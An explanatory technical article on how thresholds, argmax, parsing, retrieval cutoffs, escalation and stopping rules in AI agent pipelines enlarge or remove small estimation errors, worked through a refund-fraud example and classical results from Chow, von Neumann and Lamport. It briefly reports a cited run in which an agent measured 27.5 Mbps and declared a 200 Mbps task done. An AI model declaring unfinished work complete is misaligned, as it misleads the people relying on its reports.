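# How thresholds and discrete decisions enlarge errors in AI agent pipelines

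## From an estimate to an action

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and observes the result. Most of the quantities it uses are continuous, such as the model's score for each possible next word, a search engine's similarity score for each document, and a classifier's estimate of the probability that a transaction is fraudulent. But its actions are discrete. It pays a refund or doesn't, calls one tool rather than another, and continues or stops. The agent therefore has to convert numbers into choices, and a small error in a number can either leave the action unchanged or change it completely.

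### The agent loop

The software around the model, called its scaffold, builds the model's input, executes its tool calls (requests to outside programs, such as a database search) and manages the loop. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, break one round of the loop into steps. A round starts from a state, which consists of the user's goal, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, the available tools and the current condition of the outside world. The scaffold passes part of this state to the model as text. The model generates its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A parser, which is ordinary code, extracts an action from the output. A tool carries out the action and returns an observation, which the scaffold adds to the state before the next round. A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is all the rounds in one attempt at a task. A pipeline joins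 several models, programs or agents so that the output of one becomes the input of the next.

Two runs of the same agent can differ at four levels: the token, the model output (a sentence, a plan, a block of structured data), the action, and the outcome for the user or the business. Many differences stay at the token level, as when two replies word the same apology differently, but others carry through to higher levels. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of two database queries, one for customers whose status is "active" and one for customers whose status is "active" or "pending". The queries differ by only a few tokens but fetch different sets of customers.

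### A refund claim

One example will recur. A support agent at an online shop receives a refund claim, estimates the probability that the claim is fraudulent, and then approves or refuses it. Approving a fraudulent claim loses the shop $90. Refusing an honest one loses it $10. The figures are illustrative, but the task is a common one in research on agents. The test agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026), for instance, has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility before any money moves, and escalate instead of paying when the customer is not eligible. (Escalation means handing the decision to a person or a stronger model.)

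An agent's estimate can be badly wrong before any decision rule is applied to it. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, wrote 300 tasks set in a shop's back office. In many of them, the visible details point to the wrong decision, and the evidence that clears the customer is in an order history or log that the agent has to open. On a sample of these tasks, without hints, eight models scored between 32.0% and 54.8% for their decisions. The tasks were designed to mislead, so these scores don't predict performance on ordinary claims, but they do show that a confident first impression can differ greatly from the record.

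### Steps, margins and flips

The simplest rule for the refund agent is a threshold, the value of the estimate at which the action changes. Suppose, for example, that the shop sets it at 0.30, though the right value depends on the two costs. The agent then refuses any claim with an estimated fraud probability of 0.30 or more and approves the rest. A graph of the action against the estimate is a step function, flat except for a jump at 0.30.

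The margin is the distance between the estimate and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.30, a claim whose correct estimate is 0.29 has a margin of 0.01, so an error of 0.02 upwards turns an approval into a refusal. A change of action caused by an error in the estimate is called a flip. A claim whose correct estimate is 0.80 has a margin of 0.50, and it is still refused if an error ten times as large lowers the estimate to 0.60. Applying the threshold also discards information. Estimates of 0.31 and 0.95 both become "refuse", and a program that receives only the verdict cannot tell them apart.

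With more than two options, the usual rule is argmax, which picks the option with the highest score. The margin is then the gap between the highest score and the second highest.

A model's own decisions can shift gradually with its confidence, without a sharp threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o multiple-choice questions with an option to decline. The model declined half the time when its confidence was about 77%, and the shift from declining to answering was gradual on either side of that point. This gradual shift describes the average over many questions, since the model still either answers or declines each one.

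Using a fixed threshold also assumes that 0.30 means the same thing every time. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the agent is calibrated, about 30 of every 100 claims that it rates at 0.30 turn out to be fraudulent. Calibration is a property of many estimates taken together, and it doesn't guarantee that they are useful. An agent that gave every claim the shop's overall fraud rate would be perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish fraudulent claims from honest ones. Another agent might rank claims in exactly the right order but give them all probabilities that are too high, so that too many claims exceed a sensible threshold.

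### Where the choices happen

An agent turns estimates into actions many times in a run, and only some of the thresholds it uses were chosen with care.

| Decision point | What goes in | What comes out | What gets lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token selection | A score for every token in the vocabulary | One token | How close the other tokens came |
| Parsing | Generated text | A command, or a rejection | Wording and reasoning; often the cause of a rejection |
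| Retrieval | A similarity score for each document | A short list | Every document below the cut |
| Routing | A prediction of which model will cope | One model | How near the call was |
| Tool choice | A ranking of tools | One tool call | The runners-up |
| Plan branch | Beliefs about facts not yet observed | One sequence of steps | The chance that a belief is false |
| Escalation | A degree of doubt | Act, or hand over | The degree |
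| Stopping | Evidence of progress | Continue, or finish | Which parts of the task nobody checked |

Token selection is the most frequent discrete decision. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case in which a support agent has four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. The model's scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which the softmax formula converts into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Greedy decoding picks the highest-scoring token (argmax), so it looks up the order every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it escalates in about one run in five and denies the request in about one in fifty. Both methods add only the chosen token to the text. Real systems split a name like "lookup_order" into several tokens, and two runs diverge at the first token that differs. Greedy decoding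 removes the random draw, but tiny numerical differences can still change which token it picks when two scores nearly tie.

A parser turns the model's finished text into an action. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) defines the parser as a fixed function from text to executable commands, and many parsers accept only text that fits the required format. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models on output that had to match a written specification, and 1,126 of 3,997 attempts failed. One model, asked for an identifier for an entity whose name was a street address, returned "888_7th_avenue". This rendered the name faithfully, but the specification required a letter at the start. In a plain count of rejections, that reply would count the same as one with no data. The most common fault was a harmless-looking set of marks around the data that labels it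 as code. When Verma removed the marks from 681 such replies, only 48.0% passed. The rest had a second fault that was missing from the original error message.

The loss can be close to total. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) required models to end each message with a tag naming the current stage of the task. Under the strict parser, GPT-6 Astra scored 0% throughout because it put every reply inside an extra layer of formatting. With that layer removed, its tags were correct 99.6% of the time before it acted and 100% in mid-task, but only 48.1% once the task was complete. Other systems discard the reasoning by design. *AgentFairBench* (2026) restricts most of its agents' replies to a yes-or-no action and a score, with no field for a reason.

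Many retrieval systems choose what the model reads by ranking documents by similarity to the question and keeping a fixed number. Song, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k*, point out that similarity scores are spread differently for different questions, so the same cutoff admits irrelevant passages for one question and drops essential ones for another. A system can instead require a minimum similarity, but someone has to choose that minimum. *Evaluation of LLMs in retrieving food and nutritional context for RAG systems* (2026) tried three values, the average distance between items in the database and one standard deviation above and below it, and kept the one that retrieved best.

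Tool choice often involves two cuts, since a search system first draws up a shortlist and the model then picks from it. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, measured the first cut separately. On one benchmark, a fixed shortlist of five contained the right tool for 64.7% of requests. It necessarily missed the right tool whenever that tool ranked between sixth and twentieth, and better judgement can't help a model choose a tool it never saw. A method that varied the length of the list included the right tool for 16.7% of those requests, though its overall coverage was slightly lower, at 61.9%. Showing more tools can also make the model choose less accurately. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 93.1% of the time from the variable lists, which were shorter, and 87.1% of the time when it always saw five.

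Routing applies a threshold to the choice of model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a question goes to the larger model if the smaller one's predicted chance of success falls below a set value. With that value at 0.6, one such system matched the larger model's 91.2% accuracy on mathematics problems at 17% lower cost, so a threshold can save money even though it discards the exact estimate. In a cascade, the choice comes after the first model has answered. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) has a small model grade students' work and state its confidence from 0 to 100. If that confidence is below the threshold, the larger model's grade replaces the small model's rather than being averaged with it. Some cascades use the margin to decide when to switch models, and *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) includes it among nine candidate signals.

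Thresholds are harder to notice in plans. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a set of rooms with unknown connections and gave some of them statistical hints, such as that room 3 lies west of room 8 "83% of the time". Some of these agents had to write the layout into a file for a conventional planning program, and in such a file a connection either exists or does not. The agents entered likely connections as facts, more often when the percentage was higher, and the file left out the 17% chance that room 3 was somewhere else. By committing to a full plan in this way, agents with hints needed about 40% fewer model calls than cautious agents that planned only over what they had observed, but they also attempted more actions that the environment rejected. The hints were accurate in every experiment, so the paper's claim that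 wrong hints cause harm is an inference.

Some agents use explicit thresholds for uncertainty. The prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tells the model to rate how underspecified the request is from 0 to 1, and to ask the user once the rating reaches a set value. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) uses two thresholds within a single step, one for ending the model's reasoning and one for handing the action to a stronger model.

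A score discarded at a threshold can help catch later errors, as a case similar to the refund example shows. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), a classifier scored 60 transactions, a threshold turned the scores into verdicts, and an agent then investigated and gave its own verdicts. The agent disagreed with the classifier on eight cases and was wrong on six of them, often giving a coherent written rationale for the wrong answer. After seeing these results, the researchers devised a rule that sent a case to a person when the agent and classifier disagreed and the classifier's score was at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule caught two cases, both of them agent errors, but it was applied to the same 60 cases that informed it, so it is more an illustration than a test.

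The last choice in any run is to stop. Wang and colleagues examined 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that 13 rely on a stop signal that the model generates, such as a set phrase, a call to a "finish" tool, or a turn that contains no tool call. In one run, the task was to restore a customer's connection to at least 200 megabits per second. The model measured 27.5 and declared the task done, and the software ended the run. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) describes stopping too early as turning an unsupported intermediate state into a final answer. Scaffolds also add cruder limits. The example loop in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compresses the agent's history when it fills 80% of the available space, calls a person when it detects no progress over three steps, and allows 50 steps by default.

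### Errors and failures

An error is a wrong number, belief or step, and a failure is a run that misses its goal. The literature does not use these terms consistently. Verma counts every rejected output as a failure, even if the next attempt succeeds, and *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes a single "failure step" that cascades through a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the older usage in reliability engineering, where an error is a deviation in the system's state and a failure is a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver. In that usage, a malformed tool call that the agent corrects is an error but not a failure, while an unauthorised disclosure is a failure even if the final answer is right.

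The difference affects what the published numbers mean, especially in studies of which step caused a run to fail. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) picks the earliest step that, if corrected alone, would have made the run succeed. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) uses a language model to identify the "root-cause error", the earliest step that leads to the wrong outcome. Wang, Wen and colleagues, who also used a language model as annotator, recorded the point where the agent's state first went wrong in a way that led to the failure. In 37 of 88 runs, that point came before the step that human labellers had marked as decisive. Two papers can therefore report different results for how early errors arise, even when they describe the same runs.

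For the refund agent, an estimate that is 0.02 too high is an error on any claim, but it causes a failure only if it pushes an honest claim over the threshold. A failure can also occur when the estimate is correct. If the agent rates a claim at 0.20 and approves it, the claim may still be one of the 20 in 100 that are fraudulent, and the shop loses its $90.

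## When a threshold enlarges an error and when it removes one

Errors in an estimate flip the action more often when more cases lie close to the threshold. The harm from a flip depends on how far the threshold is from the point where the two actions are equally good.

### How often an error flips the action

Let p be the probability that a refund claim is fraudulent, given everything the agent has seen. The agent estimates this probability as p + e, where e is the error, and refuses the claim if p + e reaches the threshold τ. If e is +0.02, the agent refuses claims it would otherwise have approved, but only those with p at most 0.02 below τ. If e is −0.02, it approves claims it would otherwise have refused, but only those with p less than 0.02 above τ. In both cases, the error changes the action only for claims within a range of p as wide as the error.

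The number of claims in the strip depends on the density of claims at the threshold, written f(τ). A density of 1 means that a strip 0.01 wide holds 1% of all claims. If the errors are independent of p, and small enough that the density hardly changes across the strip, then averaging over the errors gives

flip rate ≈ f(τ) × mean absolute error.

With a density of 1 and errors of plus or minus 0.02, 2% of claims flip.

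The density is therefore an amplification factor, if amplification means the share of actions changed per unit of error. At a density of 1, the average disturbance stays the same size but is concentrated in fewer claims. An error of two percentage points in every estimate flips the action on 2% of claims and leaves the other 98% unchanged. At a density of 5, the same errors flip 10% of claims. At a density of 0.1, they flip 0.2%, so the threshold has removed most of the error.

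Errors of this size are easy to produce. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that predict the possible outcomes of an action and give each a probability. In one small test on synthetic cases, reordering the description of the situation alone moved the predicted probability of a hazard by 2.83 percentage points on average and by 15.56 at most.

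If the errors do depend on p, the formula should use the mean absolute error among claims near the threshold. Large errors on obvious frauds don't change any decisions, so a model's average error over all cases is a poor guide to how many of its decisions are wrong.

### Where the threshold should be

The best position for a threshold follows from the costs. Approving a claim with fraud probability p has an expected cost of $90 × p, and refusing it has an expected cost of $10 × (1 − p). The two are equal at p = 0.10, where each action costs $9 on average. This is the indifference point. Below it approving is cheaper, and above it refusing is cheaper. When correct decisions cost nothing, the general formula is

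indifference point = cost of a wrong refusal ÷ (cost of a wrong refusal + cost of a wrong approval).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the version that also allows for the costs and benefits of correct decisions. The best action can therefore be the one suited to the less likely case. The refund agent should refuse a claim rated at 0.12 even though the customer is probably honest, just as a bank can reasonably decline a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

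Elkan's card example also shows that the right threshold can differ from case to case. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing is worth $20 if the payment was fraudulent and costs $20 if it wasn't. The two choices have equal expected value when the probability of fraud is about 0.15 for a $100 payment and about 0.04 for a $1,000 payment. A bank that used 0.15 for every payment would have the wrong threshold for most of them.

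Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) covers systems that can also decline to decide. Under Chow's rule, the system declines when the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds a limit set by the relative costs of errors and rejections. Suppose that a person can review a refund claim for $5 and always gets it right. The agent should then approve the claim if the probability that it is invalid is below 0.056, refuse it if that probability is above 0.50, and escalate it in between. If a review cost more than $9, the agent should never ask for one, because the better of approving and refusing never has an expected cost above $9.

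Both rules assume correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and it proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. The separate thresholds did better in its tests on satellite and aerial imagery.

### What a flip costs

Approving a claim with fraud probability p costs $100 × (p − 0.10) more than refusing it, so approving is cheaper when p is below 0.10. The size of the difference is the expected cost of choosing the wrong action, and it shrinks to zero at the indifference point, p = 0.10.

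Suppose the threshold is at 0.10, the density is 1 and every estimate is 0.02 too high. The flipped claims have p between 0.08 and 0.10, so choosing wrongly costs between $0 and $2 on each, or $1 on average. Since 2% of claims flip, the error costs $0.02 per claim. The share of claims that flip and the average cost of each flip are both proportional to the error, so the cost per claim is second order, meaning proportional to the square of the error. Doubling the error to 0.04 raises the cost to $0.08 per claim.

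Now suppose the threshold is at 0.30, so the agent approves claims between 0.10 and 0.30 that it should refuse. If the density is 1 over that range, this mistake costs $2.00 per claim even if the estimates contain no error. Errors in the estimates then have very different effects depending on their direction.

| Threshold | Error in the estimates | Claims that flip | Average effect of a flip | Change in cost per claim |
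| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | Always +0.02 | 2% | $1 lost | +$0.02 |
| 0.10 | Always −0.02 | 2% | $1 lost | +$0.02 |
| 0.10 | +0.02 or −0.02, equally likely | 2% | $1 lost | +$0.02 |
| 0.30 | Always −0.02 | 2% | $21 lost | +$0.42 |
| 0.30 | Always +0.02 | 2% | $19 saved | −$0.38 |
| 0.30 | +0.02 or −0.02, equally likely | 2% | $21 lost or $19 saved | +$0.02 |

A steady error of −0.02 makes the agent approve claims between 0.30 and 0.32, each of which costs $20 to $22 more than a refusal would. The share of claims that flip is still small, but each flip is expensive, so the total cost is first order, meaning proportional to the error. A steady error of +0.02 saves money because it moves the effective threshold towards 0.10.

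Symmetric errors mostly cancel, but only on average. Over 10,000 claims, they turn about 100 refusals into approvals, which loses $2,100, and about 100 approvals into refusals, which saves $1,900, for a net loss of $200. At a threshold of 0.10 the net loss is also $200, but it comes from 200 flips that cost about $1 each. A shop that looked only at its monthly total couldn't tell the two cases apart, although in the first each flip shifts about $20.

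The cancellation also depends on claims being spread evenly around 0.30. If more claims lie just below 0.30 than just above it, symmetric errors produce more savings than losses. If the density of claims falls by 5% of its value for each increase of 0.01, the extra $0.02 disappears.

These are all expected costs, and the outcome of a single claim varies much more. If the correct estimate is 0.09 and the agent refuses, there is a 91% chance that the customer is honest and the refusal costs the shop $10, and a 9% chance that the refusal saves it $90, which averages to a loss of $1. An honest customer who is refused loses the whole refund because of an error of one or two percentage points.

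### An inherited threshold

The main experiment of Shi and colleagues shows a steady error meeting a threshold that nobody has adjusted. In a simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube past an object that it must not touch. A small language model reads a description of the scene and gives a probability for each of 12 outcomes, nine of which are hazards. The system carries out the push if the total probability of a hazard is at or below a threshold. With a hazard costing three times what a success is worth, the researchers chose a threshold of 0.23, using the model's original estimates. (The cost formula gives 0.25 if every push ends in either a success or a hazard.)

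They then trained the model further with a common method, in which a judge compares two outcomes and picks the one closer to what happened. The judge was truthful, but the method made the model put 39 to 43 points of probability on outcomes that didn't occur in the simulation, some of which were hazards. With the threshold still at 0.23, the share of pushes the system wrongly rejected rose from 1.7% to about 13%, though it never wrongly allowed one. Its utility per decision was 3.2 points lower than that of a model trained on the same comparisons with a better objective, on a scale where a success is worth 100.

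Raising the distorted model's threshold to between 0.42 and 0.46 removed the loss. The model's hazard probabilities were too high but still ranked the pushes nearly correctly, so the higher threshold separated safe pushes from dangerous ones about as well as before. Elkan similarly recommends finding the threshold by experiment for naive Bayes classifiers, whose probabilities tend to be too extreme but correctly ranked. Finding a threshold this way, however, requires cases with known outcomes, which the comparisons were meant to replace.

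In the same experiment, the steady error helped when the penalty for a hazard was nine times the reward for a success. The distorted model did 5 to 6 points better than the comparison model because its inflated estimates acted as an accidental safety margin. Both models still did worse than the original, and the advantage disappeared with more training data.

### How the published bounds compare

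Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proves a general limit on what errors can cost at a threshold. The setting is a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one partway through an answer. The small model keeps a running estimate of the probability that its own answer will be right, and it escalates when the estimate falls below a threshold. Shaikh compares it with an ideal agent that uses the same threshold but has the correct estimate, and shows that

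excess cost ≤ L × mean absolute error + cost gap at the threshold × flip rate.

L is both the cost of a wrong answer and the rate at which the cost gap grows as the estimate moves away from the indifference point ($100 in the refund example). At that point the cost gap is zero and only the first term remains.

An earlier draft of the paper left out the second term, and Shaikh retracts that version with a counterexample. Let L be 1, the indifference point 0.75 and the threshold 0.50. If the correct estimate is 0.49 but the agent's estimate is 0.51, the agent carries on when it should have escalated, and the loss is 0.26. The first term alone would limit the loss to 0.02, while adding the second raises the limit to 0.27.

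The proof is short. An error causes a loss only when the correct and actual estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The distance from the correct estimate to the threshold is then at most the size of the error. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (Jakaite and Schetinin, 2026) uses the same argument for averages of decision trees, with the sum of the losses from the two types of error in place of L.

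These bounds hold for any distribution of cases, so they can be very loose. For the refund agent at 0.10, Shaikh's bound is $100 × 0.02, or $2.00 per claim, a hundred times the actual $0.02. Most of the gap arises because the proof averages the error over all claims, though only 2% of them flip. Counting only those claims would give $0.04. That is still twice the actual figure, because flipped claims are on average only half the error away from the threshold. Jakaite and Schetinin's bound is also loose. For a sample of 40 cases, with error costs of 1 and 2, they bound the excess cost at 0.393, more than their figure of 0.383 for the total cost of the best possible decisions.

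Without some assumption about the distribution, though, nobody can tighten the bound much. If every claim had a correct estimate just under 0.12 and the agent rated them all just under 0.10, it would approve every one and lose almost $2.00 on each. Research on calibration has found the same two extremes. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes calibration decision loss, the most anyone could lose by trusting a miscalibrated prediction in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) proves that, for one broad class of decision rules, this loss is roughly between the square of a certain calibration error and the error itself.

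Shaikh also relates the bound to quantities that a developer can measure, including the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). At the indifference point, the excess cost is at most L times the square root of the gap between the agent's Brier score and that of the correct estimates. Expected calibration error is less informative because it measures calibration alone. A large value proves that the estimates are bad, but bad estimates can also produce a small value. For example, the agent that gives every claim the shop's overall fraud rate has an expected calibration error of zero, and if that rate is 6% it approves every fraud.

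A new threshold can compensate for wrong estimates if they still rank cases in the right order, but not if some bad cases look exactly like good ones. The robot experiment shows that Shaikh goes too far in concluding that "thresholds cannot compensate for a miscalibrated posterior" (the posterior is the agent's estimate). Shaikh's simulation included such misleading cases. When 30% of the tasks that the small model would fail produced the signals of success, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system escalated less often.

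### The margin condition

Classification theory has an assumption that fills the gap between these extremes. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, consider classifiers that estimate a probability and compare it with 1/2. Their margin condition limits how many cases can lie near that threshold: the share of cases within a distance t of it is at most C × tᵅ, for some constants C and α. (The condition leaves out cases exactly at 1/2, where either answer is equally good.)

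The exponent α describes how quickly cases thin out towards the threshold. At α = 0 the condition sets no limit on how many cases lie near the threshold, so all of them may be crowded around it. If cases are spread evenly around the threshold, α is 1, because a strip twice as wide holds twice as many cases. If α is 2, cases become rare near the threshold, and if α is infinite, there is an empty gap around it.

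If no error is larger than δ, only decisions on cases within δ of the threshold can flip, and each flip adds a cost at most proportional to δ. The share of cases that close to the threshold is at most of order δ^α, so the excess cost is at most of order δ^(1 + α). This bound is first order in δ when cases may crowd at the threshold (α = 0), second order when their density there is roughly constant (α = 1), and third order when α = 2. The $0.02 in the refund example corresponds to α = 1. If there is an empty gap around the threshold, errors smaller than the gap add no cost.

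Audibert and Tsybakov showed that classifiers of this type can learn very fast, because most of the remaining error in the probabilities lies where it doesn't change a decision. Their paper aimed to correct statisticians' suspicion that such classifiers generally learn more slowly than methods that search directly for the best decision rule. Shaikh saw the same effect in a simulation where the agent had only 25 labelled runs to learn from. Errors in its estimates added about 1% to its total cost, because the estimates seldom stayed near the threshold for long.

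### When the costs are incomplete

The second-order result holds only when the threshold is at the true indifference point, and a threshold is only as accurate as the costs used to set it. Suppose an honest customer who is refused also stops buying from the shop, which loses the shop another $29. A wrong refusal then costs about $39 instead of $10, and the indifference point moves from 0.10 to 0.30. A shop that used only its refund ledger would still set the threshold at 0.10 and would refuse many claims it should approve. A steady error of +0.02 would then cost it about $0.54 per claim rather than $0.02. The shop could not detect the problem from the agent's estimates or the ledger.

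A threshold can also be set badly when it ignores that one action can be undone and the other can't. In Shaikh's setting, escalation is final, but a model that continues can still escalate at the next step, with more evidence. The simple rule compares escalating now with finishing the answer alone, so it ignores the value of waiting. In simulation, this put the threshold at 0.828 for the first token. The model's estimate started below that, at 0.60, and the rule escalated 62% of tasks after a single token. The best policy used thresholds between 0.02 and 0.08 for most of the answer and 0.75 at the end, when no more evidence could arrive. It escalated 40% of tasks, compared with 68% under the simple rule, and it cost less and was slightly more accurate (96.0% against 93.4%).

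For an agent that can issue payments, delete files or send messages, this effect usually works in the other direction, because acting is the step the agent can't undo. A threshold set as if acting and waiting were equally reversible will be too permissive. The calculation also treats each decision as separate, so it needs more care when one decision changes the evidence for the next, as in a control loop.

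### How thresholds remove noise

A digital circuit applies thresholds billions of times a second and makes almost no errors. If a circuit represents 0 by zero volts and 1 by five volts, with a threshold halfway between, a disturbance of 0.3 volts doesn't change which value the circuit reads. The density of signals at the threshold is practically zero, so by the flip-rate formula the flip rate is too. The circuit then outputs a fresh zero or five volts, which removes the disturbance before the next stage.

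John von Neumann worked out how far this principle could go when the parts themselves are unreliable, in lectures given in 1952 and printed in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. The basic part is a "majority organ", which has three inputs and outputs whatever at least two of them carry. If each input is wrong with probability η and the organ itself fails with probability ε, the output can be wrong with probability up to ε + 3η, so errors can grow from stage to stage. But if the inputs are supposed to agree and their errors are independent, the limit falls to ε + 3η², because two inputs have to be wrong at once. With η at 0.05 and ε at 0.01, the first limit is 0.16 and the second is 0.0175.

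Von Neumann then replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same message. A "restoring organ" shuffles the bundle and passes the wires through majority organs in groups of three. If a share α of the incoming wires is active, the share of active outputs is about

3α² − 2α³.

A bundle that should be silent but has 10% of its wires active comes out with 2.8% active after one pass and 0.23% after two. A bundle with 45% active improves only to 42.5% after one pass. If exactly half the wires are active, half are still active in the output, and any small difference from half grows by a factor of about 1.5 with each pass. So the device shrinks errors near the two ends of the scale and enlarges them in the middle.

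The method works only if the parts are reliable enough. If a majority organ fails with a probability of one in six or more, no arrangement of this kind can keep the message from eventually becoming random. For a complete network built from a different basic part, von Neumann put the limit on each part's failure probability at about 1.1%. He counted a bundle as malfunctioning if between 7% and 93% of its wires were active. If each part failed 0.5% of the time, bundles of 1,000 wires would malfunction in about 3% of operations, and bundles of 10,000 in fewer than one in a billion.

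This works when the signals start far from the threshold and their errors are independent. The shuffling preserves that independence. An agent's estimates often meet neither condition. Mixed evidence about a refund claim puts its fraud probability near the threshold, and engineers can't move it to a safer value. Whether errors are independent is also the main uncertainty in voting among several samples from one model, which a later section covers.

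### Deciding by a deadline

*Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) explains why adding an "undecided" option for close calls can't remove the difficulty. It is named after an old puzzle about an ass that starves between two equally attractive bales of hay. Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1, and an ass that starts at either bale stays there. Lamport assumes that the ass's position after t seconds depends continuously on where it started, so a tiny change in the start makes only a small change in the position. As the starting point moves from one bale to the other, the position after t seconds must then pass through every value between 0 and 1. So for any t, there is a range of starting points from which the ass is still between the bales after t seconds. A continuous physical process therefore can't guarantee a discrete choice based on a continuous input, including the choice of "undecided",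 within any fixed time.

Adding an "undecided" option doesn't help, because the system must still decide whether it is undecided. For example, a driver who resolves to stop at a railway crossing whenever the call is too close must still judge whether it is too close. Random noise doesn't help either, since it is as likely to push the system into the balanced state as out of it.

Adding a $5 reviewer to the refund agent replaces its single threshold at 0.10 with two, at 0.056 and 0.50. If the density is 1 at both, errors of plus or minus 0.02 flip 4% of claims instead of 2%, but the flips cost the same $0.02 per claim in total. With a density of 1 over the whole range, escalation still saves about $0.89 per claim, because the reviewer judges the ambiguous claims better than the agent does. The agent remains just as sensitive to small errors at its new boundaries.

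Lamport's time limit applies much less directly to software. A program that compares a stored 0.2999 with 0.3000 finishes in a fixed number of steps, because the hardware already stores the digits as clearly separate voltages. The limit does apply when a computer reads signals from outside, for example when a device sends a request just as the processor checks for one. The circuit can then produce an in-between voltage, which some parts of the machine treat as 0 and others as 1. Designers can't rule this out, but the chance that the circuit hasn't settled falls exponentially with the time they allow, so a short wait makes it negligible.

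A program avoids the endless wait by giving up continuity. It always answers on time, but near the boundary its answer depends on the last digit of the estimate. Similarly, when an agent judges whether a tool replied before a timeout, a millisecond can determine which branch of the plan it follows.

An agent that gathers evidence until it is sure is closer to Lamport's original case, because it may take a very long time to decide a borderline claim. Shaikh proves that, if each new piece of evidence is informative and independent, the chance of being on the wrong side of a threshold falls exponentially with the number of pieces, much as it does for the circuit. But if the agent has read the order history and the claim still stands at 0.10, waiting doesn't help, and the agent has to choose at the deadline. Lamport observes that it hardly matters which choice the circuit makes, as long as it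 makes one. For the refund agent, that is true only at the indifference point, where an arbitrary choice costs almost nothing. At a threshold of 0.30, a wrong choice costs about $20.

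## From a rounding difference to a different tool call

The smallest errors in an agent's estimates come from rounding. If a computer adds the same numbers in a different order, a token's score can change in its last digits. This usually has no effect on the output. But when the two highest-scoring tokens have nearly equal scores, the change can reverse their ranking. The agent then writes a different token, which sometimes leads to a different tool call and a different result.

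### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits plus an exponent. If the format keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Language models often use formats nearly as coarse as this. FP32, the standard 32-bit format, keeps about seven decimal digits. Of the two common 16-bit formats, FP16 keeps about three and BF16 between two and three. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16 the total is 1.0078 if the computer adds the two small numbers first, but exactly 1 if it adds them to the 1 one at a time. In FP32 both orders give the same total.

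A token's score is the result of many sums, some with thousands of terms, so the order of addition can affect it at many points. Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order to parallel threads on the GPU (the processor that runs the model), which may finish in a different sequence each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that this explanation is wrong for text generation. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical results every time.

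The size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, affects how the server adds up numbers. When the batch is large, each processor core can add up whole rows by itself. When it is small, some cores would otherwise sit idle, so the software splits each row among several cores and then combines the partial sums. The refund agent might therefore score the same claim slightly differently depending on how many other customers are writing in. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on a standard server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

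### When a rounding error changes a token

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for a numerical error to change which token scores highest, and so which one greedy decoding picks. For at least one rival token,

error in the rival's score − error in the leader's score > leader's score − rival's score.

An error that moves both scores equally has no effect, however large it is.

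Suppose the refund agent is about to write either "approve" or "refuse", and the exact scores are 20.07 and 20.05. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so it stores 20.07 as 20.125 and 20.05 as 20.000, and the agent picks "approve". If a different order of addition makes the first score 20.06, BF16 stores that as 20.000 too. The scores now tie, and the software applies a fixed rule, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. If that token is "refuse", the customer gets a refusal. Rounding acts as a threshold, here at 20.0625, and it has enlarged a difference of 0.01 in the score to 0.125.

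Yuan and colleagues recorded a similar real case. In one BF16 run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%. The first run's probabilities correspond to a score gap of 0.125, so the two scores were probably one rounding step apart in that run and practically tied in the second.

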